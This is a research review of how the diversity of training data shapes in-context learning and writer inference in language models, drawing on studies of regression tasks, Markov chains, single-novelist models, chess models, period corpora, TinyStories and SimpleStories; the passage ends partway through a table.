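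On this account, the threshold depends partly on how long training lasts. With an intermediate number of tasks, a model first learns the general method and later switches to the list. The time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the general predictor. In the urn game, their models kept drifting slowly towards the list even with many urns. However, they measured how close a model was to one predictor relative to the other, whereas Raventós and colleagues based their claim on its distance from ridge regression. A model can move closer to both predictors at once, so the two findings may be compatible.

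They also disagree about the word "non-Bayesian" in the earlier paper's title. Raventós and colleagues use it because the model departs from the best predictor for its training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with the whole bell curve as its starting belief instead of a list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the starting beliefs one assumes the model has, including its preference for simple solutions.

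Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a threshold without fitting any numbers to the results. Their data also resemble a corpus by unlabelled writers more closely. Each document comes from one of D topics, and a topic specifies how often each of K words appears. The choosing predictor needs about D × K word frequencies, and a model can learn these accurately only when

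N · T > D · K

where N is the number of documents and T is the number of words in each. In other words, the corpus must contain more than K words of text per topic. The general method is much shorter:

p(next word is a) = (number of times a has appeared + 1) / (t + K)

where t is the number of words so far. With two possible words, this is the formula for the coin with an unknown bias. The amount of text a model needs to learn it does not depend on D, so with enough topics it comes first.

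One-layer transformers matched these predictions well. With 512 topics and 32 words, the loss on new topics at first fell with the loss on known ones. As the corpus grew further, the models learned the individual topics and became worse at following new ones. With only 32 topics and 64 words, the trained models did worse on new topics than they would have by giving every word the same probability. The model of the barrister's two moods had the same problem with a stranger's text.

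A model can adapt to a source it already knows after a much shorter passage than it would need for a new one. The number of words it needs to recognise one of D known topics grows only with the logarithm of D, so doubling the number of topics adds a small, fixed number of words. To estimate a new topic from nothing, the model has to read at least as many words as there are in the vocabulary.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that as the corpus grows, a model will eventually lose the ability to follow new topics unless something limits the model's size or training. But their calculation cannot fully explain the regression threshold. With 32,768 tasks, the eight-layer transformer saw about 3,900 sequences per task, which gave it about 62,000 examples to learn each task's eight numbers. That was far more data than it needed to learn the list of tasks, so something about the network or its training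 must have prevented it from doing so.

### Competition between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for that obstacle inside the network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes over ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models learned to recognise the training chains and could not follow new ones. With more, they learned a general method, although many later switched to recognising chains. Extrapolating from how long the switch took with fewer chains, Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000, a model of this size would never switch, because it cannot store them all.

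They explain the first threshold as a competition between two circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better early in training contributes more to the output and receives more of the training signal, which holds the other back. To test this, they slowed down the circuit for the general method, and the threshold roughly doubled. They also gave the network the true identity of each chain, which made the chains easier to recognise and so raised the threshold tenfold.

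Higuchi and colleagues found that hiding a source's label helps a model learn to infer the source. In the experiment by Gibson and colleagues, hiding the label also made the model more likely to learn a method that works for new sources, which is another reason unlabelled text could matter.

The recognising circuit combines evidence from the whole sequence into a summary of which chain produced it. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another chain's sequence, the model's predictions followed the other chain. This circuit therefore passes a version of the control test for simulating a writer. The circuit for the general method is an induction head, which follows the source by repeating patterns from earlier in the sequence, without identifying which source it is.

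These small models could infer where a sequence came from when trained on few sources, but they could follow new sources only when trained on many, and then without needing to identify them. This complicates the view that a mixture of many writers teaches a model to infer who is writing. A mixture of three writers, like the one in Andreas's encyclopedia, might encourage that inference more than a mixture of thousands. But Gibson and colleagues also show that, in some network designs, a circuit that recognises known sources can implement the general method too, so a larger model might represent new sources in a similar way to known ones.

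*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives a simpler picture of the same change. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rose during training, but with 100 it fell steadily. The change is not a phase transition in the strict physics sense, because the analysis does not consider what happens as the network and the dataset become infinitely large.

### Burstiness and rare items

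The number of sources is only one feature of a corpus that encourages a model to rely on context. Another is burstiness. An item is bursty if it appears in clusters, so a passage that contains it once is likely to contain it again. A writer's habits make words bursty. In the corpus by the barrister and the blogger, one "whilst" makes another in the same document more likely.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied burstiness and the number of items separately. They used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A transformer saw eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then had to label a ninth. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times, and a second character also appeared three times so that the model could not succeed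 by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the researchers picked all the characters at random.

Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. To test whether it could look them up, the researchers showed it two characters from outside the training data, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. They then asked it to label another example of one of them.

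When 90% of the training sequences were bursty, the model became better at this test as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, but worse at recalling memorised labels. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters. They then produced 12,800 characters by rotating and reflecting the images, which improved in-context learning further. Some of this gain may have come from characters that look the same when rotated or reflected, because the same image could then have several labels.

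A separate experiment showed that several labels per character do help. Each character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one. Of their experiments, this is probably the one most like a corpus by many writers, who may use the same word differently but are usually consistent within a document.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, offer a mathematical explanation of these results. They analysed small transformers that can predict the second token of a pair either from a memorised association or by finding the pair earlier in the text. The memorising circuit forms first. After that, the circuit that uses context receives only a fraction of the training signal it would otherwise receive:

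fraction = f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

where f_r is the proportion of rare tokens, whose associations the model cannot memorise, and f_v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. Burstiness has the opposite effect, since a pair that appears b times in a long passage multiplies the signal by about b.

Suppose a corpus consists of one woman's diaries, in which "my sister" is always followed by "Jane". The model can memorise the name, so looking for it earlier in the text would barely improve its predictions. If the diaries come from thousands of people, the name varies between documents but rarely within one, so the model has to look back to predict it. If 10% of tokens are rare, the fraction of tokens that require looking back is 0.10 when common associations never vary and 0.55 when they vary half the time.

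A single novelist could provide the same variation by giving every heroine a different sister. Her books would also be bursty, with names and places that appear constantly in one book and never in another. So the features that Chan and colleagues identified, though common in text by many people, can also occur in text by one person.

They also found that recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did not learn to use the context in this way. Yet Xie and colleagues got their best results from an LSTM, which had to recognise one of five known concepts. The experiments differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that recognising a known source requires different abilities from learning about a new one.

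### What changes when the sources are people

Raventós and colleagues drew every number in every task independently, so knowing the first number in w doesn't help predict the second. The general method can therefore only estimate each habit from examples of that habit. But people's habits are correlated, and a writer who uses "color" is likely to use "elevator" too. A model that only counted words would not predict "elevator" from "color", and neither would an induction head that had not yet seen "elevator". To make that prediction, a model has to learn what the population of writers is like.

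There is some evidence that models can learn about a population. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a bell curve, models trained on enough tasks came to match the best predictor for that distribution. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to tasks that are not spread evenly in all directions, and finds that models still change from memorising to generalising. In this theory, a model trained on more varied tasks can infer their shared structure more accurately. These results, like Joshi and colleagues' experiment with clusters of agents, suggest that a model could learn which habits go together if it saw enough people who had them.

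A shared language and culture could make a new writer easier to follow, because the model only has to learn how this writer differs from others. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes tasks that vary in only a limited number of ways. Models trained on diverse tasks of this kind learned the common structure first, after which they learned the differences much faster. They could also generalise to kinds of task that had zero probability in training. By analogy, a model might be able to follow a sarcastic surgeon even if its corpus contained sarcastic people and surgeons but nobody who was both.

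Because of this similarity, an additional writer may add very little variety. The thousand clerks who fill in the same form may show almost no differences that a model can detect, whereas two random regression tasks almost certainly differ in all eight numbers.

Writers also contribute very unequal amounts of text, whereas Raventós and colleagues used every task equally often. When Chan and colleagues made some written characters much more common than others, a model could memorise the common ones and still use context for new ones. This worked best when the characters' frequencies followed a skew similar to that of words in many natural languages. If the same is true of writers, a model could learn a famous novelist's habits individually but rely on a general method for someone who wrote a single forum post. This is consistent with the condition Cagnetta and Christensen derived, under which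 a model can learn a source individually only if it has enough text from that source.

The threshold cannot be converted into a number of writers. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure its diversity. Even in regression, where the tasks are easy to count, the threshold varied with model size, weight decay and the number of dimensions. A writer has no known number of dimensions and may count as several sources.

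The experiments show that adding sources can give a model a new ability, as well as more sources to choose from. They are better evidence that variety matters than the single-concept experiment by Xie and colleagues, because they vary the number of sources over a wide range and test the model on new ones. They support the view that a model needs many different sources, which a corpus by many people usually contains and a corpus by one person might.

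## Models trained on one author, on product reviews and on chess games

Regression tasks and urns are very different from human writing. Studies of human text offer less control, but some can separate the effect of having few writers from that of having few subjects. If a model needs a range of writers, one trained on product reviews or chess games should still learn to infer something about the people behind the text, and one trained on a single novelist should have trouble simulating anyone else. If a range of subjects matters more, the model trained on the novelist should do better.

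### One model for each novelist

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained separate models on eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. They wanted a way to identify who wrote a disputed book. Each model was a small version of GPT-2 with random starting weights, so it had never processed text by anyone else. The researchers set aside one book by each author and trained each model on 643,041 tokens from its author's other books, about three times the length of *Mansfield Park*. They stopped when the training loss reached 3.0, which is roughly equivalent to giving the correct token a 5% chance. They repeated the process with ten random seeds.

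For every author and every seed, the model trained on an author's other books predicted the held-out book best. Assigning each book to the model with the lowest loss therefore always gave the right author. A clear gap between the model's own author and the others appeared after one or two passes through the training text for seven of the eight authors, and after 77 passes for Twain.

The models learned more than subject matter. L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson both wrote books about the land of Oz, but each writer's model also did better than the other's on a non-Oz book by its own writer. The researchers also trained models on text in which a marker replaced every content word, leaving only words such as "the" and "of". These models still learned reliable differences for five of the eight authors. With only the parts of speech left, the number fell to three, so one novelist's grammar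 seems to predict another's fairly well.

This is strong evidence that each model specialised in its author, but not evidence that it could not adapt to another. Suppose the model trained on Austen starts a passage by Melville with a loss of 6, gradually adjusts to him, and ends with a loss of 4, for an average of about 5. A model that did not adjust and stayed at 5 would have the same average, and the model trained on Melville, with an average of 4, would do better than both. Stropkay and colleagues compare losses averaged over chunks of 1,024 tokens, and these averages cannot distinguish the two cases.

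### Measuring adaptation to another novelist

The loss at each position in a passage would distinguish them. For a model trained on author A and passages by author B, let

D(A, B) = loss over tokens 1–100 − loss over tokens 901–1,000

Loss usually falls over a passage even when the author is familiar, because the characters and the subject become clear, so the useful comparison is between D(Austen, Melville) and D(Austen, Austen). If the first is larger, Austen's model makes up some of its initial disadvantage on Melville over the passage. If the two are equal, the model adapts to the story but not to Melville. Stropkay and colleagues do not report this comparison.

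A larger drop could still come from simple copying. To rule this out, a researcher could have the model predict the same page of *Moby-Dick* twice, once after an extract from Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and once after an extract from H. G. Wells. *Bartleby* is set in a law office and shares few names or subjects with a novel about whaling. If the *Bartleby* extract improved the prediction more than the Wells extract did, the model would probably be using something about how Melville writes.

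If Austen's model failed this test, the cause might be the small amount of training text, 643,041 tokens, rather than the single author. To separate the two, a control model could be trained on the same amount of text from several authors, for example about 92,000 tokens from each of seven novelists, with the eighth kept for testing. The networks are small and Stropkay and colleagues have published their code and data, so the experiment would be easy to run. But seven novelists might be too few to make a difference, since models needed far more sources than that in the experiments on regression tasks and Markov chains.

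### The sentiment neuron

Product reviews are the opposite case, with a narrow purpose and many writers. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read one byte (usually one letter) at a time and learned only to predict the next byte. The training data had no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

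The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the network's hidden state, which consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. One unit alone was enough to tell positive from negative film reviews on another website with 92.3% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy only to 92.9%.

The unit also controlled what the network wrote. When the researchers held the unit at its positive extreme, the network generated praise for hammocks and trousers. At the negative extreme, it generated complaints about broken products and wasted money. The researchers gave sample reviews but did not measure how often this worked, and some of the negative reviews contained praise. They suggest that this may be because the corpus had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

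A narrow corpus can therefore teach a model to infer a hidden variable and use it. This variable, the review's verdict, was worth learning because knowing it improves predictions for the rest of the review. If the corpus contained only one-star and five-star reviews in these proportions, the network would need at most 0.65 bits of information per review to work out the verdict.

However, the unit followed the sentiment of the current passage, so it could change partway through a review, and the same customer can like one product and dislike another. Its changes resemble the moods of a single writer more than the difference between two people. To find out whether the network also represented the reviewers, researchers would have to look for something in its activations that stays the same when one person praises one product and criticizes another.

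The narrow subject matter did limit which variables the network learned. On Yelp, where people review restaurants and other businesses, its accuracy barely improved after the classifier had about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues think this is partly because the network was insensitive to hospitality and atmosphere, which matter little in product reviews. It also did poorly at judging how similar two sentences were in meaning, in a test based on descriptions of images and videos. A model trained on reviews might learn to write as a satisfied or disappointed customer, but it has had little opportunity to learn how either would write other kinds of text, such as love letters.

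### Estimating a chess player's skill

Records of chess games are even narrower, but the players' skill affects nearly every move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a model would learn to estimate this skill. He trained two transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, written as strings of moves without the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill. The larger transformer, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, learned to make legal moves 99.8% of the time without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

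Karvonen trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained network was right 69.3% of the time, so some information about skill is available without training the network. Leaving out the players in between also made the task easier, since most of the games fell between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen earlier tried to predict the exact rating, the probe's average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

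He then tried to change the model's estimate. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. Adding this "skill vector" to the model's activations should make it play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make it play like a weaker one. Each model played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. In half of the conditions, the games began with 20 random moves. The table shows the percentage of games won, counting a draw as half a win.

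| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector might have made the models play worse simply by damaging them, although over 98% of their moves were still legal. The improvements are better evidence, because damage would not make a model play better. They were largest after the random moves. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the model continues the game as weak players would. The probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model could have played much better from these positions, but its low estimate of the players' skill made it play worse.

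These results satisfy the tests for inference and control better than the sentiment neuron does, because skill belongs to a player and usually lasts for the whole game. The evidence for imitation is weaker, because Karvonen measured how often the models won, and a model with the vector subtracted might lose by making mistakes that no human beginner would make.

The chess models show that a model trained on a narrow corpus can infer something about a writer, but they do not show that the corpus needed games by many players. One player's games, from her first lesson until she became a master, might have been enough. Karvonen did not train a model on one player's games, or on games by players of equal strength, so he could not measure what the variety of players contributed.

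### Models that receive the rating as a label

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) and *Chessformer* (2026) describe later chess models that receive the two players' ratings as part of the input, so they do not have to infer skill. The models were built to predict human moves, and the ratings help them do it. But if they resemble the models that Higuchi and colleagues trained on labelled grammars, the ratings may also make them worse at inferring a player's strength from a few moves.

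Such models are still useful for studying what happens once a model has an estimate of the player. For *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2, which also takes ratings as input, blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one. The low rating could stop the model from representing important facts about the position, or the model could represent them but not act on them.

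The researchers trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a position into a choice of move. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Strengthening internal features related to the relevant concepts raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

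The second finding is more telling than the first because the concepts only describe where the pieces stand, so any model that represents the board accurately might encode them, even if it couldn't find the right move. The retrained layer shows that the information needed for the best move was also present. Jiao and colleagues selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at high ratings, so their results may not extend to other positions. The results are consistent with the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, in which a model seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before producing the one that suited the agent.

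This helps to explain why models have trouble ignoring what they know when they imitate less knowledgeable people. A model trained on chess players of all levels may have to suppress a better move it could have found in order to play like a beginner. A model trained only on beginners would have less to suppress, but it might be unable to play like anyone else.

### Changing the mix of players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did vary the players in the training data, but they were studying how well the models played. They trained transformers on Lichess games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. As in Karvonen's experiment, the text did not include the ratings. They then had the models play at different temperatures. The temperature setting controls how often a model plays its most probable move.

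Suppose a model gives the best move in some position a probability of 30% and each of seven blunders 10%. At the normal temperature of 1, it blunders 70% of the time. Near zero, it always chooses the best move. A model trained on players who usually blunder, but in different ways, can therefore usually choose the best move. Near a temperature of zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

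Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the corpus with a rating limit of 1500 varied less in their moves than players in the corpora with lower limits. But the corpora also differed in the average strength of their players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. The researchers also prove that a model could outperform a single expert whose mistakes are random, so a variety of people is not always necessary.

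Their theory does not cover imitating a particular player, because it assumes that a new randomly drawn player chooses the move in each position. Earlier moves then contain no information about who will choose the next one, so the best prediction is the average over all players. In a real game, however, the same person makes every move for White. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might do better by weighting the players according to the evidence, as in the formula for a mixture of writers, but leave this for future work.

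Combining the two chess experiments would address the question more directly. Researchers could train one model on games by players with similar ratings and another on games by players with a wide range of ratings, keeping the average rating and the number of games the same. If only the second model could distinguish weak from strong play in new games, the variety of players would be the likely reason. Adding more players of the same strength to the first corpus would then show whether the number of players also matters.

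### Models trained on text from one period

A collection of old books is narrow in a different way: it covers a limited period but includes many writers and subjects. Several groups have trained models from scratch on such collections, mainly to keep out knowledge of later events. One of these, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text written before 1931. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, Talkie-1930 can identify the US president in 1936, so some later material got into its training data.

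*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well Talkie-1930 and other models represent particular points of view from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions come with descriptions of the context, often including the writer's background. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and specifies an answer by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu credited Indians, while one of the wrong answers, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Learning only a general "old-fashioned" voice would give a model no good basis for choosing Basu's answer.

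One version of the test compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the authentic answer and to three to seven wrong ones. On questions that called for a short passage to fit a particular context, Talkie-1930 ranked the authentic answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for Talkie web, a model of the same size whose name suggests modern training text. But many of the wrong answers were modern imitations, so a model could score better by recognising period style without understanding the writer's point of view. Guessing would score between about 12% and 25%, depending on the number of wrong answers, so even Talkie-1930's result is modest.

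On questions that required the models to write new passages or dialogue, a version of Talkie-1930 tuned to follow instructions scored 32.9 out of 100. GPT-5.6, a much more recent commercial model, scored 71.7, and authentic answers average 90. GPT-5.6 can reason at length before answering, and Talkie's tuning left it poor at following complicated instructions, so the gap does not show that modern text is better for learning historical voices.

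To check whether the descriptions of the writers mattered, Underwood and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions. Its score on the same type of question fell from 68.0 to 54.3. This is a simple form of the control test, but they did not repeat it with Talkie-1930, where the result would be more informative about the effect of a restricted corpus.

Talkie-1930 showed one sign of difficulty moving between the voices in its corpus. The tuned version's answers sounded, on average, about 13 years too recent. Underwood and colleagues point out that the model's training text probably contains more books from the later decades, and that training a model only on old text does not guarantee that it will learn the differences within that text.

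## Models trained on TinyStories and other synthetic stories

TinyStories consists of about two million short stories that OpenAI's language models wrote using words a young child would know. It has little of the variety of writers found in product reviews and chess games, or the variety of subjects found in a novelist's books. If a model trained on these stories can infer something about how a passage came to be written, that ability does not depend on a wide range of human writers or subjects.

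### How Eldan and Li made the stories

Small language models trained on ordinary text often write nonsense. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether this was because English is difficult or because the training text covers too many subjects. They needed a corpus with normal grammar and simple reasoning but little factual knowledge, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories of a few paragraphs for three- and four-year-olds.

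Without added constraints, these generator models produced very repetitive stories, even at a high temperature. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words. Each request required the story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective chosen at random from this list. It also named a random selection of story features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. One request asked for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote a story about Lily, who decorates her room in an ancient house before a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

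Most of the models Eldan and Li trained on TinyStories had between 1 million and 35 million weights, and the largest had about 80 million. Each model completed about 50 story openings ten times, and GPT-4 graded the completions out of ten as if a student had written them. A model with eight layers averaged 8.6 for grammar, 9.3 for consistency with the opening and 7.0 for creativity. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, trained on web text, averaged 6.4, 6.0 and 4.3 on the same measures.

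The comparison favours the small models, because they were trained only on children's stories. GPT-4 was also grading imitations of a corpus it had helped to write. But the sample stories leave little doubt that the small models can write fluently and keep to a plot.

### What the stories leave unstated

Each story has its own required words and features, so the stories do not come from a single unchanging process, though they look as if they do. The training text does not include the requests for these words and features, so the features are latent variables, and some can influence a story from beginning to end.

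In one test opening, a girl called Katie is walking her cat when a mean-looking man says he wants to take it. One model continued the story with the man running off with the cat, which Katie never saw again. Another had him apologise. Suppose half of the requests used to generate the training stories asked for a bad ending, and a threatening stranger appears early in 30% of the resulting stories but only 10% of the others. When the stranger appears, the probability of a bad ending rises from 50% to 75%. A model that makes this inference will predict the rest of the story better, just as it would by inferring who was writing.

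Eldan and Li list six story features, which allow at most 64 kinds of story. If all 64 were equally common, the corpus would contain about 31,000 stories of each kind. In the experiments on Markov chains, models trained on so few sources learned to recognise those sources but not to follow new ones. The words each story must include vary much more. If the word list contained equal numbers of verbs, nouns and adjectives, there would be 125 million possible combinations, far more than there are stories.

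The features also cover few of the ways writers differ. Asking for a moral comes closest to specifying a writer's aim, because the story then has to teach something. But none of the features affects the narrator's knowledge or beliefs, such as what they know about surgery or believe about vaccines.

Another latent variable in the corpus is whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote each story. A probe could test whether the trained models represent this difference, regardless of whether a generator model counts as a writer. Eldan and Li did not try this.

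TinyStories has a second version, TinyStories-Instruct, in which some of the instructions come before each story. These can include the required words, the features, a summary and a sentence that must appear, so a model can often read that the story will end badly instead of having to infer it. Higuchi and colleagues found that labels can make a model worse at inferring a hidden source from a short prompt, so the original version is probably better for teaching inference.

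### Keeping track of characters

A model can follow several characters through a story without being able to write as more than one narrator. Eldan and Li used a small set of prompts to test whether models could follow characters. In one, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says her name is Jane and asks for theirs. A model with 28 million weights had Alice introduce herself and Jack. A model with 2.5 million weights had Alice say her name was Daisy, and a one-layer model with 21 million weights had Jack say he was Jane.

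The one-layer model failed all six prompts of this kind, but it answered some factual questions correctly. Eldan and Li conclude that depth (the number of layers) matters more for keeping track of a story, while width matters more for recalling facts. Six prompts with one completion each are weak evidence, but GPT-4's grades also suggest that depth matters more for consistency than for grammar.

Other prompts required the models to give characters different preferences. When Ben said he wanted to go to the park instead of the swimming pool, most of the models had Lily say she wanted to go to the pool. When Lily disliked swimming and her father wanted to take her to the pool, the 28-million-weight model had her refuse and ask to play with her toys at home, while the 2.5-million-weight model had her agree to go.

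These are simple forms of character simulation, and a model could produce some of them by learning that disagreements in children's stories usually contain the word "no". None of the prompts gave a character a false belief. In a better test, Lily would put her doll in a box and leave the room, and Ben would then move it to a drawer. A model that predicts Lily will look in the box has kept her beliefs separate from what the narrator has said.

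Eldan and Li found some evidence of how the networks keep track of characters. In a model with only 1 million weights, one neuron responded strongly when a story first introduced its main character. In a one-layer model, an attention head (a component that moves information between words) linked most of the words in a story to the names of its two characters. They did not test whether editing either component changed the stories. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) suggests that TinyStories is suitable for developing simple circuits, including one that identifies who receives something in a sentence, but this is an expectation rather than a result.

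### Adopting another writer's voice

No published test appears to have measured whether a model trained on TinyStories can adopt a different writer's voice. Eldan and Li tested their models on openings from children's stories, so the models could succeed by always writing in the same voice. Their high consistency scores therefore show that they can maintain the voice they learned, but don't show whether they can write in another.

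One opening is about a talking pumpkin that is sad because it cannot move. All the models trained on TinyStories continued with a suitable story, usually about a little girl who visits the pumpkin. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, wrote a line about going to Paris and then continued with what reads like an interview with an athlete about his teammates. This is a bad continuation, but it shows that GPT-2 has learned how athletes talk to reporters. A TinyStories model could not make this mistake because it was never trained on an interview.

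Eldan and Li showed that the models' stories are not copies. They cut off 100 training stories after about 40% of the text and had the models finish them. The new endings differed greatly from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences did not occur in the training data. Eldan and Li acknowledge that the models might still be reusing plots with different details, and even if the plots are new, a single narrator could tell all of them.

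"TinyStories: How Small Can Language Models Be and Still Speak Coherent English?" tested whether a model could combine instructions in a new way. The model was trained on a version of TinyStories-Instruct in which no story came with both a summary and a list of required words, then given both. In the published example, the summary described a bus that becomes jealous of a new car, has an operation to make it faster and befriends the car. The model's story used all three required words and followed most of the summary, but left out the operation. This is modest evidence that a small model can recombine what it has learned, which it would also need to do to write as an unfamiliar kind of person. But the model had been trained on each type of instruction separately, whereas a new voice might contain words and habits that the corpus never included.

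### Author personas in SimpleStories

*SimpleStories* (Finke, 2025) reports that researchers widely use TinyStories to study what happens inside language models. But its stories are formulaic, and 59% of them contain the phrase "once upon a time". *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more varied replacement, with about 2 million stories in English and 2 million in Japanese.

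GPT-4o-mini generated the stories. Each request specified one of 63 themes, one of 48 topics, one of 23 styles and one of 26 narrative features. For example, a story might be a lyrical one about responsibility that involves secret societies and includes an inner monologue. The researchers often also specified the first letter of the story and the part of speech of its first word, so that the stories would not all open the same way. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of the stories.

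A third of the requests also told GPT-4o-mini to write as one of 23 personas, including a pedant, a mother, a hopeless romantic and a cruel person. If each persona was equally common, the English corpus contains about 29,000 stories by each, which makes it much better suited than TinyStories to studying how models infer what kind of person wrote a text.

However, the personas may not differ much in practice, because a cruel author who never writes anything violent may sound much like the others. According to the SimpleStories project notes, the team removed the "bad ending" feature because it had sometimes led to disturbing stories in the original. Finke and colleagues also found no violent stories in their corpus, which they attribute to the generator model's training.

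To test whether the instructions had affected the stories, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read 200 of them and choose each story's labels from the full lists. It identified the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. Random guessing would be right between 2% and 4% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict the same four labels from their own models' activations, and the probes did better than GPT-4o-mini for all but the smallest model.

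The style result is the closest thing to evidence that these models infer a voice. However, a probe could often identify a style from individual words, since a melancholic story is likely to mention tears. Probes on a network with random weights reached about 40% of the trained network's accuracy. When the researchers disabled attention, which lets a network combine information from different words, the probes kept between 50% and 80% of their accuracy. Individual words therefore explain much of the result, although the trained network does more than pass them on.

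The researchers generated several stories from each request as variations on the same idea. If some variations were in the probe's training set and others in its test set, the probe could also have succeeded partly by recognising the idea.

They did not probe for the author persona. Researchers could use SimpleStories to apply the inference and control tests to a corpus written by one generator model. For example, they could edit the activations and see whether the pedant's voice changes to the romantic's.

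### Comparing the two collections

Finke and colleagues report that models trained on SimpleStories learn more from the same amount of text than models trained on TinyStories, and are easier to interpret. They compared SimpleStories models with between 1.25 million and 35 million weights to a TinyStories model with 68 million, including the weights that represent its vocabulary. A GPT model graded 200 stories from each model on a scale from 0 to 100. The SimpleStories models scored higher overall, although the TinyStories model came close to the best of them on grammar.

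Much of this advantage came from the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. The researchers designed a tokenizer with 4,096 tokens for SimpleStories, whereas the TinyStories model used GPT-2's, which has 50,257. When they trained a SimpleStories model with GPT-2's tokenizer instead, its coherence score was 26.7 points lower. They acknowledge that they did not make a custom tokenizer for TinyStories, so it is unclear how much the more varied stories contributed.

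An interpretability experiment compared the pairs of tokens linked most strongly in the weights of two one-layer models, one trained on TinyStories and the other on SimpleStories. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was between the start of a story and "once". Many other strong links joined whole words that often appear together, and 6% to 10% of the strongest links involved stray characters from encoding errors. In the SimpleStories model, almost all of the strongest links joined parts of the same word, such as "spir" and "al".

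This suggests that a formulaic corpus leads a model to store stock phrases in its weights. It does not show that a more varied corpus makes voices easier to find inside a model. Finke and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of how easy a model is to interpret.

### Simple language or regular text

The TinyStories models may have succeeded because the stories use easy language or because the stories are highly predictable. The stories are predictable because the generator models wrote them from similar instructions. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) separated the two possible causes by making predictable stories in difficult language.

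Llama 3.1, an open model, wrote two collections of stories from almost the same template. LlamaTales-Jr imitated TinyStories, while LlamaTales-GRE was meant for college-educated adults and had to use advanced vocabulary. Both used the same story features. A third corpus, FineWeb-Edu, was a filtered collection of web pages included for comparison. Each corpus had about 1 billion tokens. A larger version of Llama 3.1 rated samples for readability and coherence, and its readability ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (a correlation of 0.74).

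| Corpus | Reading level (US school grade) | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 92.6 | 90.1 |
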